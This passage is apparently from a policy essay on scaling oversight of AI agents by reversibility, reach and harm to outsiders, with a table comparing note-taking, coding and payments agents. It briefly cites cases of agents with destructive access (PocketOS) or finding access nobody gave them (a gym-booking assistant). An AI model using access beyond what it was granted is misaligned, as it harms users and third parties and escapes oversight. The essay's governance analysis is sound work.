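A middle option between a rule for every agent and no rule is to require more checks as the possible harm grows. The most important factors are whether anyone can undo the action, how much the agent can reach, and whether the loss would fall on outsiders. The six agencies lean toward this approach. They recommend that several agents agree on moderately risky actions and that a person also approve the most serious ones. They also suggest giving an agent little access at first, extending it gradually, and revoking it if needed.

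Requiring these checks by default might add little work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through its API, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A check that applied only to those calls wouldn't affect most of an agent's work. The figure is uncertain because a Claude model classified the calls and couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. The share of irreversible calls will probably rise as more agents deal with customers and handle money.

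| | Note-taking agent | Coding agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo its actions? | Yes, while the notes stay in the user's folder | Mostly, until the code goes live | Often not, once money has left |
| What can it reach? | One person's meetings | One project, or everything on the developer's computer | Customers' orders and the company's money |
| Who else could it harm? | People in the meeting, if the notes leak | Users of the software | Customers, and anyone it charges by mistake |
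| Minimum requirement | Access to that user's meetings only, with no power to send | Sandbox, no live credentials, separate approval for release | Single-transaction tokens, total limits, a delay where possible, a person for large sums, full records |

The note-taking agent needs hardly any oversight as long as its access is narrow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only its user's. One change to its permissions fixes that. An approval prompt for every note would be pointless, and a reviewer model would probably cost more than any harm it prevented.

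A coding agent can work freely inside its project, since the developer can throw away a bad edit. The checks should be required once the agent's work can affect other people, which usually means the live system. To change that system, the agent would need a credential it doesn't otherwise have, and somebody would review the finished change once instead of approving 50 commands along the way. A hospital would need that review, though a hobbyist whose program has no users could reasonably skip it.

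The payments agent should face the strictest checks, but a person shouldn't have to approve everything it does. The shop's refund agent would come close to meeting the requirement with its 50-pound limit, a cap on total refunds, a record of who authorised each payment and an hour's delay. That delay wouldn't work for a trading agent, which would need a tighter limit on its losses instead.

The weakness is that companies would rate their own agents, and most would prefer a low rating. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, which might help a service decide whether to admit it. But agents change faster than certificates do, so a note-taking agent's certificate would be out of date as soon as its owner let it email the notes to clients.

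Attaching the requirement to the permission would be more reliable. Any agent that gains permission to send messages outside the company would then be subject to the rules for doing so, regardless of how its owner describes it. This would have mattered at PocketOS, where the agent would have received a low rating because its task was routine, regardless of what it could delete with the token within its reach.

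Even this wouldn't cover an agent that finds access nobody gave it. Andrew's assistant, which booked gym classes, would have passed all three tests. His case calls instead for a duty on the booking service, which would make sense even if all customers booked for themselves.
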